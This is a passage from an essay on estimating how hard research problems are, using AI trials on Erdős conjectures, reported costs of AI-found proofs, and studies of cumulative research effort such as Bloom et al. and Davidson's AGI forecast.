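| 3 years | 6 to 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 years | 11 to 24 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 years | 23 to 40 | 20 | 12 |

Three years is too short to distinguish these predictions clearly. A count of seven would fit Laplace's rule, but it could also easily occur by chance under a 1% hazard. The ranges are also probably too narrow, because they assume the conjectures are independent, when one new technique can settle several at once. A ten-year count would be more informative.

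Sempere suggested adding imaginary trials to the rule if it fails. For example, adding 98 years of imagined failure would give a new conjecture a 1% chance of being resolved in its first year, and a century-old one about a 0.5% chance in its next year. One could use the three-year result to choose the number of extra trials, then test that choice against the later counts.

The first count was due in November 2025, but Sempere does not appear to have published one. It would still be worth making, once any conjectures already solved by November 2022 were removed. The list was fixed in advance, so nobody could add a conjecture after its solution made it famous. The three-year period also ended before AI systems began settling open problems in large numbers in 2026. The five-year count, due in November 2027, will include those solutions, so it will be a poor test of a rule based only on how long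 each conjecture has been open.

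## Trials: AI systems set to work on fixed lists of open problems

The dated lists record years, and converting those years into effort required guessing how quickly mathematics grew. Trials of AI systems measure effort directly. Researchers fix a list of open problems, give a system the same budget for each one, and record how much of it each attempt used, including failed attempts. Nobody knows beforehand how hard the problems are, so the results can test a prior for difficulty.

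Most famous AI results come without this record. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that companies announce successes but not failures and often leave out the cost. It is also often unclear how much people guided the system, or how much of the answer was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom designed a trial to avoid most of these problems.

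### Sixty-eight conjectures at $300 each

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 of them, of which 652 were open in August 2026. Bloom chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting, and required that a human's solution to each be publishable in a high-level journal. The resulting 68 conjectures cover 65 problems, because one problem has two parts and another has three possible answers, each listed as a separate conjecture.

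Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access, but they could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's solution to problem 74 cost $218 and took 15 hours, and its solution to problem 126 cost $247 and took 16 hours. For problem 74, Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece of it was extremely close to needing only two. Astra proved that three colours are enough when the pieces are sufficiently close to needing two.

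Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000, which is $300 divided by the 3% success rate. That is more than 40 times what either successful attempt cost, so a funder who saw only those two would badly underestimate the cost of the next solution.

A pricing mistake made the trial more informative. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Failed attempts therefore cost between $545 and $572 each. With the extra money, Astra also disproved problem 1, the oldest on the list, for $405. Epoch AI left this result out of the official score because it cost more than $300. On the first attempt, two conjectures were resolved for less than $300 and one for between $300 and about $550, while the other 65 remained open.

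### What more money bought

Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different settings. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, up from two in the benchmark run.

Under a log-uniform prior, each tenfold increase in effort should solve about the same number of problems. If Astra solved three more with every further tenfold increase, the remaining 63 would take another 21 such increases, which no budget could pay for. But by 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a single OpenAI release that used a stronger model. A constant hazard of 1% a year, which Hisano and Sornette fitted to famous conjectures,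 would have given less than one solution in a year.

The dollar difficulty of a problem therefore depends on the model used. A better model shifts the whole distribution towards lower costs, so a curve fitted to the old model's results soon stops being useful.

It also makes more sense to treat the trial as a new search that started from zero than to add these dollars to the human effort that came before. Suppose mathematicians had already done $1 million worth of work on each conjecture. Epoch AI's spending, which averaged about $3,200 per conjecture, would then have increased the total by 0.3%. In the box model, with y a thousand times z, an increase that small has about a 0.05% chance of solving a problem, so we would expect 0.03 solutions among 68, but Astra found five. Either a dollar spent on Astra must have been worth far more than a dollar spent earlier on salaries, or Astra must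 have been searching where people had not looked much, and both are reasons to count its spending separately.

### The same problem, tried again

If the threshold model were exactly right for an AI system, solving the same problem from scratch would take the same effort each time. Epoch AI's repeated attempts with Astra provide a test of this prediction.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
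|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 | |

The threshold is not exact. The most expensive solution to problem 74 cost almost six times as much as the cheapest. Different settings may explain some of that gap, but the model also used different arguments. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct ones among its six solutions.

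Pure luck doesn't explain the costs either. If every dollar had the same chance of success, however much the model had already spent, the standard deviation of the costs would be about equal to their average. But for problem 74 the average is $159 and the standard deviation is $83, and for problem 126 they are $211 and $46. Ten solutions is a small sample, but the pattern looks like some unavoidable work plus some luck. Part of that work is probably writing the proof in Lean.

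Astra's success depended much more on the problem than on the attempt. On the five problems that it solved at least once, 14 of 20 attempts succeeded. On the 56 others that it tried at least twice, all 172 attempts failed. If every attempt had the same 7% chance of success, the 14 successes would probably have been spread over about 13 problems. The threshold model is therefore a fair approximation for comparing problems, but a poor guide to whether a second attempt at the same problem is worthwhile.

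If each attempt at Problem 548 has a one-in-three chance of success, the first two will both fail 44% of the time. A funder who believed in an exact threshold would then conclude that the problem was beyond the budget and miss a solution that cost $363.

The threshold model assumes that later work builds on earlier work, but independent attempts each start from scratch. If a problem needed $1,000 of connected work, ten separate attempts at $300 would all fail and one attempt at $3,000 would succeed. If success depended only on luck, the two plans would have the same chance. Adamczewski and Bloom call for a trial that varies the budget per attempt and the number of attempts separately, which would help to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

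An earlier test found a similar mixture of luck and real differences. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard problems with known answers. Each run solved six problems and together they solved eight, so both runs solved the same four.

### Why success grows with the logarithm of attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) had already tested repeated attempts on easier problems. It gave language models the same problems up to 10,000 times and counted how many they solved at least once. On a set of real software bugs, one model solved 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. On many of the tests, each tenfold increase in attempts raised the share solved by roughly the same amount.

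A single problem behaves differently. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). The problems in a test have very different values of p, some of them tiny. The system solves the easy problems early, and its slow progress afterwards comes from solving harder and harder ones.

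If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls as k^(−b). The same calculation earlier gave a Pareto distribution from an unknown constant hazard, with researcher-years in place of attempts and α in place of b. When b is zero, the density is proportional to 1/p, so p is log-uniform and the share solved rises linearly with the logarithm of k.

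Suppose p is log-uniform between one in a million and one. The share solved after k attempts is then very nearly

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) / ln(1,000,000),

as long as k is far below a million. The table compares this with two other lists of problems on which a single attempt has the same average success rate.

| Attempts per problem | p log-uniform from one in a million to one | p the same for every problem | 7% of problems always solved, the rest never |
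|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 10 | 21% | 53% | 7% |
| 100 | 38% | 99.9% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 100% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 71% | 100% | 7% |

Only the log-uniform list gives steady progress. If all the problems are equally hard, a hundred attempts solve nearly all of them, and if each is either trivial or impossible, further attempts solve no more.

Astra's results on the Erdős conjectures roughly fit a log-uniform spread. It solved three of the 68 on the first attempt, counting problem 1, and five after an average of about three attempts. If p is log-uniform over ten orders of magnitude, the expected numbers are 3.0 and 5.4. Over six orders of magnitude they are 4.9 and 9.0, but a total of five or fewer would still happen about one time in ten, so the data can't determine how wide the range is. The results are also nearly compatible with a split between problems Astra can solve and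 those it can't, although the three it solved only some of the time suggest a more gradual spread.

### Wider sweeps

Larger lists give more successes to count, but usually less information about each success. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a trial by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The agent resolved nine statements from seven problems, and it unambiguously resolved four of those problems. The list contained whichever statements volunteers had already written in Lean, including weaker variants and separate parts of the same problem.

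*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., January 2026) describes how Google DeepMind researchers ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini model, on about 700 open Erdős problems. Aletheia answered in ordinary mathematical prose, so people had to check its work. An automatic filter reduced the output to about 200 candidate solutions, which mathematicians then graded. They found that 137 were wrong and another 50 were correct only for a misreading of the question, often one that made it trivial. Only 13 answered the question as Erdős had meant it, and most of those questions had already been answered in the literature. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not difficult.

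OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was much larger. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and published 722 papers in 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 63% of the 372 groups as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. When they wrote, 42% had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

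| Trial | Problems or statements tried | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, January 2026 | about 700 | 13 | 2% |
| Proof-searching agent, formal Erdős statements | 353 | 9 | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 68 conjectures, $300 each | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 68 conjectures, all attempts | 68 | 5 | 7% |
| OpenAI, October 2026, full solutions | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |
| OpenAI, October 2026, all results | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

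These percentages don't form a trend, because the lists differ in difficulty and the later models are much stronger. Solving 2% of a list that includes forgotten problems is a smaller achievement than solving 3% of Bloom's favourites.

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average October result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000. That average covers only the problems that yielded a result. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the cost per result, including failures, was between about $1,100 and $11,000. The true figure may be higher, since failed attempts tend to run until they reach a limit. In Epoch AI's benchmark run, every failure cost more than every success.

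OpenAI had released ten other results at the start of August, and people disagreed about what those had cost. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the company had spent less than $2,000 on each one (Willison (2026)). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the total number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. This most naturally means $2,000 for all ten, or an average of $200 each. The estimate uses the prices for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the model was an early version of Astra. At Astra's later prices, the average would be about $400, which is close to what it cost to use Astra on several of Bloom's conjectures. The $2,000 doesn't include writing the papers or the Lean proofs. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried without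 success.

### From $47 to several million dollars

A few results cost far more. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. The attack, which experts had missed in two years of review, effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

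The Navier–Stokes problem took even more work. The question is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit, even when the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that they can. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

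The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems in the same effort. In a September post, Willison (2026) priced the 300 billion at $15 million, using Astra's public rates because OpenAI had not disclosed what the stronger model cost to run. At those rates, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) similarly reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

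The other 170 billion tokens, worth about $8.5 million at the same rates, went to the remaining open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. OpenAI announced one result from this work, a solution to a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents found it in about 50 hours. If they used computing at the same rate as the Navier–Stokes agents, the solution cost very roughly $40,000.

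The cost of proving the Riemann hypothesis can't be reported here, because Alpöge did not disclose how much of Anthropic's computing went into the proof, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes. The proof's length gives only a hint. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) puts it at 17.4 million lines of Lean. If a model wrote every line once, at ten tokens a line and Astra's rates, generating the text would cost about $9,000. Finding the proof presumably cost much more.

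| Problem | Approximate cost of the successful work |
|---|---|
| Erdős problem 74 | $47 to $271 |
| OpenAI's ten August results, average | $200 to $400 |
| OpenAI's October results, average | $100 to $1,000 |
| Erdős problem 1 | $405 to $1,384 |
| Euler equations | $40,000 |
| HAWK | $100,000 |
| Navier–Stokes | $6.5 million |
| Riemann hypothesis | undisclosed |

Costs range from the cheapest solution of problem 74 to Navier–Stokes, a factor of about 140,000, or just over five orders of magnitude. That is good evidence that difficulties spread widely, even among problems that all looked hard beforehand, but much weaker evidence that they spread evenly. Nobody drew these cases at random, and there are few entries between $1,000 and $1 million partly because few published trials have used budgets of that size.

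The Navier–Stokes figure may also be well above the minimum needed. OpenAI was in a hurry because it had heard a rumour that someone else had solved two of the Millennium problems. It assigned some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, so it spent part of the money looking for a proof that doesn't exist. A slower search might have cost less. But the model was much stronger than Astra, and the same search with Astra might have cost far more or failed.

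### Choosing the problems

Success rates depend on who chose the problems. Bloom had earlier criticised using Erdős problems to measure AI progress, because many of those AI had solved were obscure and could be solved with small changes to familiar methods. The 68 conjectures, by contrast, over-represent problems that have remained unsolved despite serious attention. A log-uniform prior for research questions in general should therefore give more weight to low difficulties than these results suggest.

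The list also reflects Bloom's tastes. Seven of the 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Bloom thought it would be surprising if one idea settled all seven, but it is possible. In that case, seven successes would provide little more evidence about the spread of difficulty than a single success would.

When a company chooses what to announce, the bias is harder to estimate, because a reader who sees ten solved problems can't tell whether the company tried 20 or 2,000. People can also select among an AI system's attempts at a single problem. First Proof is a set of research problems that their authors had already solved, with the answers kept private. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* explains that for some of these problems, the company used human judgment to pick the best of a few attempts to submit.

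The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who argued that one could reasonably have asked whether the earlier famous problems just happened to be easy for AI. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch for. This rules out choosing the target after the fact, though it doesn't show how much Anthropic spent on other problems that it failed to solve.

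### Answers that a computer can check

In all the trials that used Lean, a model could make hundreds of wrong attempts while creating almost no work for anyone else, because the computer rejected them. Most research lacks this advantage. Aletheia's sweep also lacked it, so mathematicians had to grade about 15 candidate solutions for each one that answered the right question.

Brown and colleagues found the same difficulty on problems without an automatic check. The chance that at least one attempt was right kept rising with the number of attempts, but the accuracy of answers chosen by majority vote, or by a second model that scored them, stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. The logarithmic gains from more attempts therefore require a way to recognise a correct answer.

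Errors still get through when people rely on proofs written in prose. Aaronson noted in November that several AI results without Lean certificates had needed to be retracted, but none with them had.

Lean also adds work, which can make a problem look harder than it is. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages of prose, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. A model with a $300 budget might find such a proof but run out of money while writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's trial would record that as a failure, so its success rates probably understate how many of the conjectures Astra could solve.

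### Starting from other people's work

An AI system that solves an open problem for $250 relies on earlier work. It has learned from a large part of the mathematical literature, and Epoch AI's agents could also search papers while they worked. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to existing methods. When that happens, the $250 covers only the last step of the work behind the solution.

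OpenAI gave the Navier–Stokes agents the solution to the Euler problem as a starting point, and its staff used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The rumour also helped, even though it turned out to be about forced Euler, a related problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. A funder who hears that someone has solved a problem can stop worrying that it may be impossible, which raises the expected return on the next dollar.

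Two teams worked on these equations in 2026, one at OpenAI and one consisting of Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Both relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The $6.5 million pays for 88 hours at the end of roughly 90 years of research, and a full estimate of D would have to include the earlier research too.

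## Measurement: how much effort a problem has already received

Every formula for the value of further work contains z, the effort people have already put into a problem, but few problems have a record of it. Mathematicians can usually say when someone posed a conjecture, and a funder can look up this year's budget for a field, but neither the date nor the budget measures the total effort put into a problem so far.

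### An error in z and an error in y

If a problem has received z = 1,000 researcher-years of work and its highest plausible difficulty is y = 1,000,000 researcher-years, then in the box model the chance that one more researcher-year solves it is 1/(z ln(y/z)), or about 1 in 6,900.

| Effort so far (z) | Highest difficulty (y) | Chance that the next researcher-year succeeds | Compared with the first row |
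|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 6,900 | |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1 in 9,200 | 1.3 times lower |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 46,000 | 6.7 times lower |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1 in 69,000 | 10 times lower |

Raising y tenfold barely changes the chance, but raising z tenfold divides it by almost seven if y stays fixed, and by exactly ten if the funder sets y as a multiple of z, as Cotton-Barratt did for fusion. Under a Pareto distribution the chance is α/z, so raising z tenfold always divides it by ten.

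Being unsure about z also raises the expected value of trying. Suppose z is equally likely to be 100, 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years, and difficulty is log-uniform between 1 and 1,000,000. The problem would still be open 67%, 50% or 33% of the time, respectively, so the fact that it is open makes the smallest z more likely. After that update, the chance that the next researcher-year solves the problem averages about 1 in 1,900, nearly four times the chance if z were known to be 1,000. About 90% of that average comes from the possibility that z is only 100.

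If a field's yearly effort R has always grown at a rate g, its total effort so far is R/g. A field with 500 researchers has used about 10,000 researcher-years if it grew at 5% a year, but only 2,500 if it grew at 20%. Cotton-Barratt's formula for a donor who gives alongside other funders is even less sensitive to errors in z, because it divides by R and uses z only inside a logarithm. But R, like z, requires choosing a unit and deciding whose work to count.

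### Open for decades, tried for weeks

In January 2026, two AI enthusiasts used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728. Terence Tao cautioned against reading too much into such results, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and mathematicians have never seriously studied many of the easier ones. If one of these stays open for 50 years before an AI system solves it, the most likely explanation is that nobody had made a serious attempt to solve it.

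Problems posed in the same year can have received very different amounts of work. Suppose one mathematician spent two weeks on a problem in 1976 and gave up, while ten mathematicians each spent 20 years on another problem posed that year. Both problems have been open for 50 years, but the second has received about 5,000 times as much work. The two-week attempt probably left no record, since people rarely publish failed attempts.

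Even a successful attempt can be missing from the record. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the same pair, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced a solution to problem 333 on Christmas morning 2025. A few hours later, another user of Thomas Bloom's website pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Effort had passed D almost half a century earlier, but the problem was still listed as open.

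Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a set of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer program can check. For the 14 problems in the first release, the contributing mathematicians estimated how many people had made serious attempts, and their answers ranged from 2–4 people to 50–100. They also guessed how long the mathematician best suited to each problem would need, working full time, to have an even chance of solving it. These guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and the contributors generally stressed that these guesses might be no better than noise.

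A count of people is only a rough measure of z, because it leaves out how long each person worked. Two people who each spent a month make a sixth of a researcher-year, while 100 people who each spent a year make 100, which is 600 times as much. The guesses about solving time have a different weakness, because they refer to the best person for the job, who may not have tried the problem. That could explain why several mathematicians failed at a problem that someone thinks would take a few weeks.

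For the full version, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* requires even the least notable problems to have been open for at least ten years and worked on by at least two independent teams. This excludes questions that nobody has tried, though the two teams could have spent only a few weeks on a problem.

### What each unit leaves out

Calendar years are the easiest unit to find but, as Tao's warning suggests, the least informative. Researcher-years measure the labor, but they count a new graduate student the same as Tao and leave out equipment. Spending includes equipment, and institutions keep accounts of it, but it misses unpaid work. For example, Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and has no research post, made progress on Erdős problem 1102, and no research budget would include his hours.

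Counting serious attempts comes closest to measuring how many approaches have failed, which is what a searcher wants to know, but people disagree about what makes an attempt serious, and ten teams may all have tried the same idea. Computing power is easy to measure precisely, but a better algorithm can do the same job with far less of it.

Spending also has to be adjusted for price changes, and the result depends on which prices are used. Suppose a laboratory spent $1 million a year when a researcher earned $10,000, and spends $10 million now that a researcher earns $100,000. If consumer prices rose fivefold over that time, its inflation-adjusted spending has doubled, yet its whole budget would still hire only 100 researchers.

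### Counting effective researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom (no connection to the Erdős website), Charles Jones and two colleagues adjusted their measure of research effort for wages. They concluded that the familiar doubling of computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, which has the same title, explains how they counted researchers. They divided spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result, which they called the effective number of researchers, is how many such people the money could have hired. Spending on equipment adds to the count, and less able researchers count for less if they earn less. Research productivity is the yearly growth rate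 of the technology divided by the effective number of researchers.

Chip density grew by a steady 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by the same factor by which effort rose. That factor depends heavily on whose research is included. The table's last column assumes that cumulative effort grew as fast as yearly effort.

| Research counted | Rise in yearly effort, 1971–2014 | Years for effort to double | Doublings of chip density per doubling of effort |
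|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's R&D, weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8 times | 14.5 | 7 |
| Baseline | 18 times | 10.3 | 5 |
| Broad count, with less weight on conglomerates | 26 times | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347 times | 5.1 | 2.5 |

Intel's figure is so high because the company was tiny in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research. A funder who used Intel's accounts to represent the industry would badly overestimate the growth of z. Whichever count is used, the steady trend fits logarithmic returns if progress is measured in doublings of density, but any two steady trends would fit in this way, whatever their cause.

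For crops, the main choice is whether to include research on herbicides and pesticides along with research on the seeds themselves.

| Crop | Rise in effort, 1969–2009, seed research only | Rise in effort including crop protection |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23.0 times | 5.3 times |
| Soybeans | 23.4 times | 7.3 times |
| Cotton | 10.6 times | 1.7 times |
| Wheat | 6.1 times | 2.0 times |

Both counts are reasonable, since pests also reduce yields. The choice between them reverses the conclusion for cotton, where research productivity fell by a factor of 3.8 on the narrow count and rose by about two thirds on the broad one.

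### Objections to the count

Some critics object to how Bloom and colleagues measured progress. A chapter published by the OECD points out that American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields went from about 100 bushels to about 150, that annual increase fell from 1.5% of the yield to 1%. Ideas became harder to find if each idea is counted as a fixed percentage increase in yield, but not if it is counted as a fixed number of bushels. Bloom and colleagues accept part of this criticism and say that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

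Duplicated work is also a problem, because if two teams make the same discovery, their combined effort overstates how much of the search they have covered. Bloom and colleagues did not adjust for this in their main results, but argued that even halving the growth rate of effort would not remove the decline. For chips, halving it would reduce an 18-fold rise in effort to about a fourfold one. Their conclusion would still hold, but the correction to z would be large.

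Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that researchers' average ability fell substantially as the research sector expanded and drew in people less suited to it. They attribute much of the fall in productivity to this change, which they expect to be temporary. If they are right, a researcher-year in 1970 represented more work than one does today, and a headcount overstates how quickly z has grown. Dividing spending by wages corrects for this only if pay closely follows research ability.

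*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), the newest challenge to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, separates ideas from economic growth. It links patents to records of all American private firms with employees. Patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar rose between 1977 and 2017, although they fell among publicly traded firms. The percentage rise in patents associated with a 1% rise in research input was mostly flat or increasing over time, whether input was measured by R&D spending, the payroll of research laboratories, the payroll of professional and management offices more generally, or a firm's total payroll.

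This is good evidence that studies of large manufacturers miss a growing share of research. It is weaker evidence about difficulty, because a patent is not the same as a solved problem and, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, the ideas that matter most for growth may go unpatented.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, likewise find that returns to manufacturing research have risen sharply, and infer that research now becomes obsolete faster. They link the change to growing technological rivalry. A competitor's better product can make a firm's research unprofitable without destroying what anyone learned from it, so faster obsolescence doesn't by itself mean that old work should drop out of z.

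### How the unit changes a forecast

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) on when AGI might arrive shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Davidson generalised Laplace's rule so that if the first trial has a 1-in-N chance of success, the next trial after n failures has a chance of 1/(N + n). Laplace's version sets N at 2, which would have given AI researchers even odds of building AGI in their first year. Davidson preferred an N of about 300 for yearly trials, after looking at how long other ambitious technologies had taken. After 64 years of failure, this gave a 16/379 chance, or about 4%, of AGI in the 16 years to 2036.

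Davidson then defined a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years. This assumes that each doubling of effort matters about equally. Davidson chose the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the rate Bloom and colleagues had found for American research as a whole, would get the same forecast as before. But the number of AI papers was growing by about 11% a year, so each year contained about two and a half times as many trials as in a typical field. The forecast doubled to 8%. Other estimates of AI research growth range from 3% to 21% a year, which would give forecasts from 3% to 11%.

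In the last version, a trial was a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone had used to develop a single AI system. That maximum had risen very fast because computing became cheaper and developers spent more on it.

| Definition of a trial | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
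| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Part of the increase to 15% comes from giving weight to a later starting date, which makes the earlier failures count for less. For the computing version, Davidson also had to convert research into an equivalent amount of computing. The conversion was based on an OpenAI analysis, which found that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. Total researcher-years had doubled about once in that time, so Davidson treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing. If developers spent $100 million on the largest system by 2036, this version gave 7%. The result rose to 13% if a doubling of research was equivalent to only one doubling of computing, and fell to 4.4% if it was equivalent to ten.

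The definitions that included more information about effort matched the actual pace of AI progress more closely because, unlike a count of years, they reflected how unusually fast AI research was growing.

### Where the effort on one problem ends

When OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, it used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Most of the people who built those tools had presumably never thought about distances between points in a plane. It isn't obvious whether z should include their work.

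One could count outside work at a discount. Suppose mathematicians have spent 100 researcher-years on a problem directly and 100,000 on neighbouring fields, and 1% of the neighbouring work is relevant. Then z is 1,100, and an extra researcher-year is worth about an eleventh of what the direct count suggests. If only 0.1% is relevant, z is 200. The discount matters more than the direct count, and it is hard to guess in advance. Before May, for example, someone carefully estimating z for the unit distance problem would probably have given algebraic number theory no weight.

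Spillovers from other problems can also raise z suddenly. Within days of the OpenAI result, mathematicians used related techniques on other important problems. Four of them, including Thomas Bloom, disproved a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture, which concerns how quickly the sums and products of a set of numbers must grow. The technique came from work on a different problem, but it added to the useful work behind that conjecture.

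Bloom and colleagues considered spillovers into the chip industry, such as a discovery in materials science that improves chips. They argued that spillovers would make research look more productive, and so could not explain the decline unless they had been larger at the start of the period. They knew of no evidence that this was the case. Their argument supports the trend they found but not an estimate of total effort, because the outside work is still missing from z.

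Sometimes it is unclear whether two tasks are the same problem. Some of Epoch AI's problems ask for a solution that beats an existing record. When someone succeeds, Epoch AI marks the problem as solved and doesn't officially replace the old target with the new record, because the new record has usually received less attention. A funder who used the old z for the new target would overstate how hard people had tried to beat it, although much of the earlier work might still be useful.

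A funder has to use the same boundary for the benefit B as for effort, wherever they draw it. If all of algebraic number theory counts as effort, B should include everything else algebraic number theory is good for.

### When a new kind of worker arrives

AI systems make z harder to define, because humans did the past work on a problem but AI may do some of the future work. Suppose people have spent 1,000 researcher-years on a problem, y is 1,000,000, and a company now runs AI agents on it for 50 agent-years. The chance of success depends on how the agents' work relates to the earlier human work.

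| Assumption | Chance that 50 agent-years succeed |
|---|---|
| An agent-year equals one researcher-year | 0.7% |
| An agent-year equals 20 researcher-years | 10% |
| Human failure rules out nothing for AI, and difficulty is log-uniform from 1 to 1,000,000 agent-years | 28% |

The last assumption goes too far, because a problem that many good mathematicians have failed to solve is probably harder for AI as well. When Epoch AI announced its trial on 68 Erdős problems, Thomas Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems of that standard. Tao had also noticed that the more of the work AI did, the simpler the solution tended to be, partly because people can cheaply run AI on long lists of obscure problems. But Astra solved five of the 68, so AI won't necessarily fail on a problem that people have failed to solve.

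Even if human and AI effort are totaled separately, as made sense for Astra's trial, human failure is still partial evidence of how hard a problem is for AI. The AI total is still small for many problems. Epoch AI noted that most of its checkable problems had never received industrial-scale computing.

That total is also harder to find than the human one, because companies disclose little and anyone with a subscription can try. Price, who dropped out of college, ran batches of problems through a chatbot and relied on others to check the answers. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who had solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because AI can do it. A count of professional researcher-years could therefore show effort on these problems falling in 2026, even as the number of attempts rose.

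## Project records: how far large projects overrun their estimates

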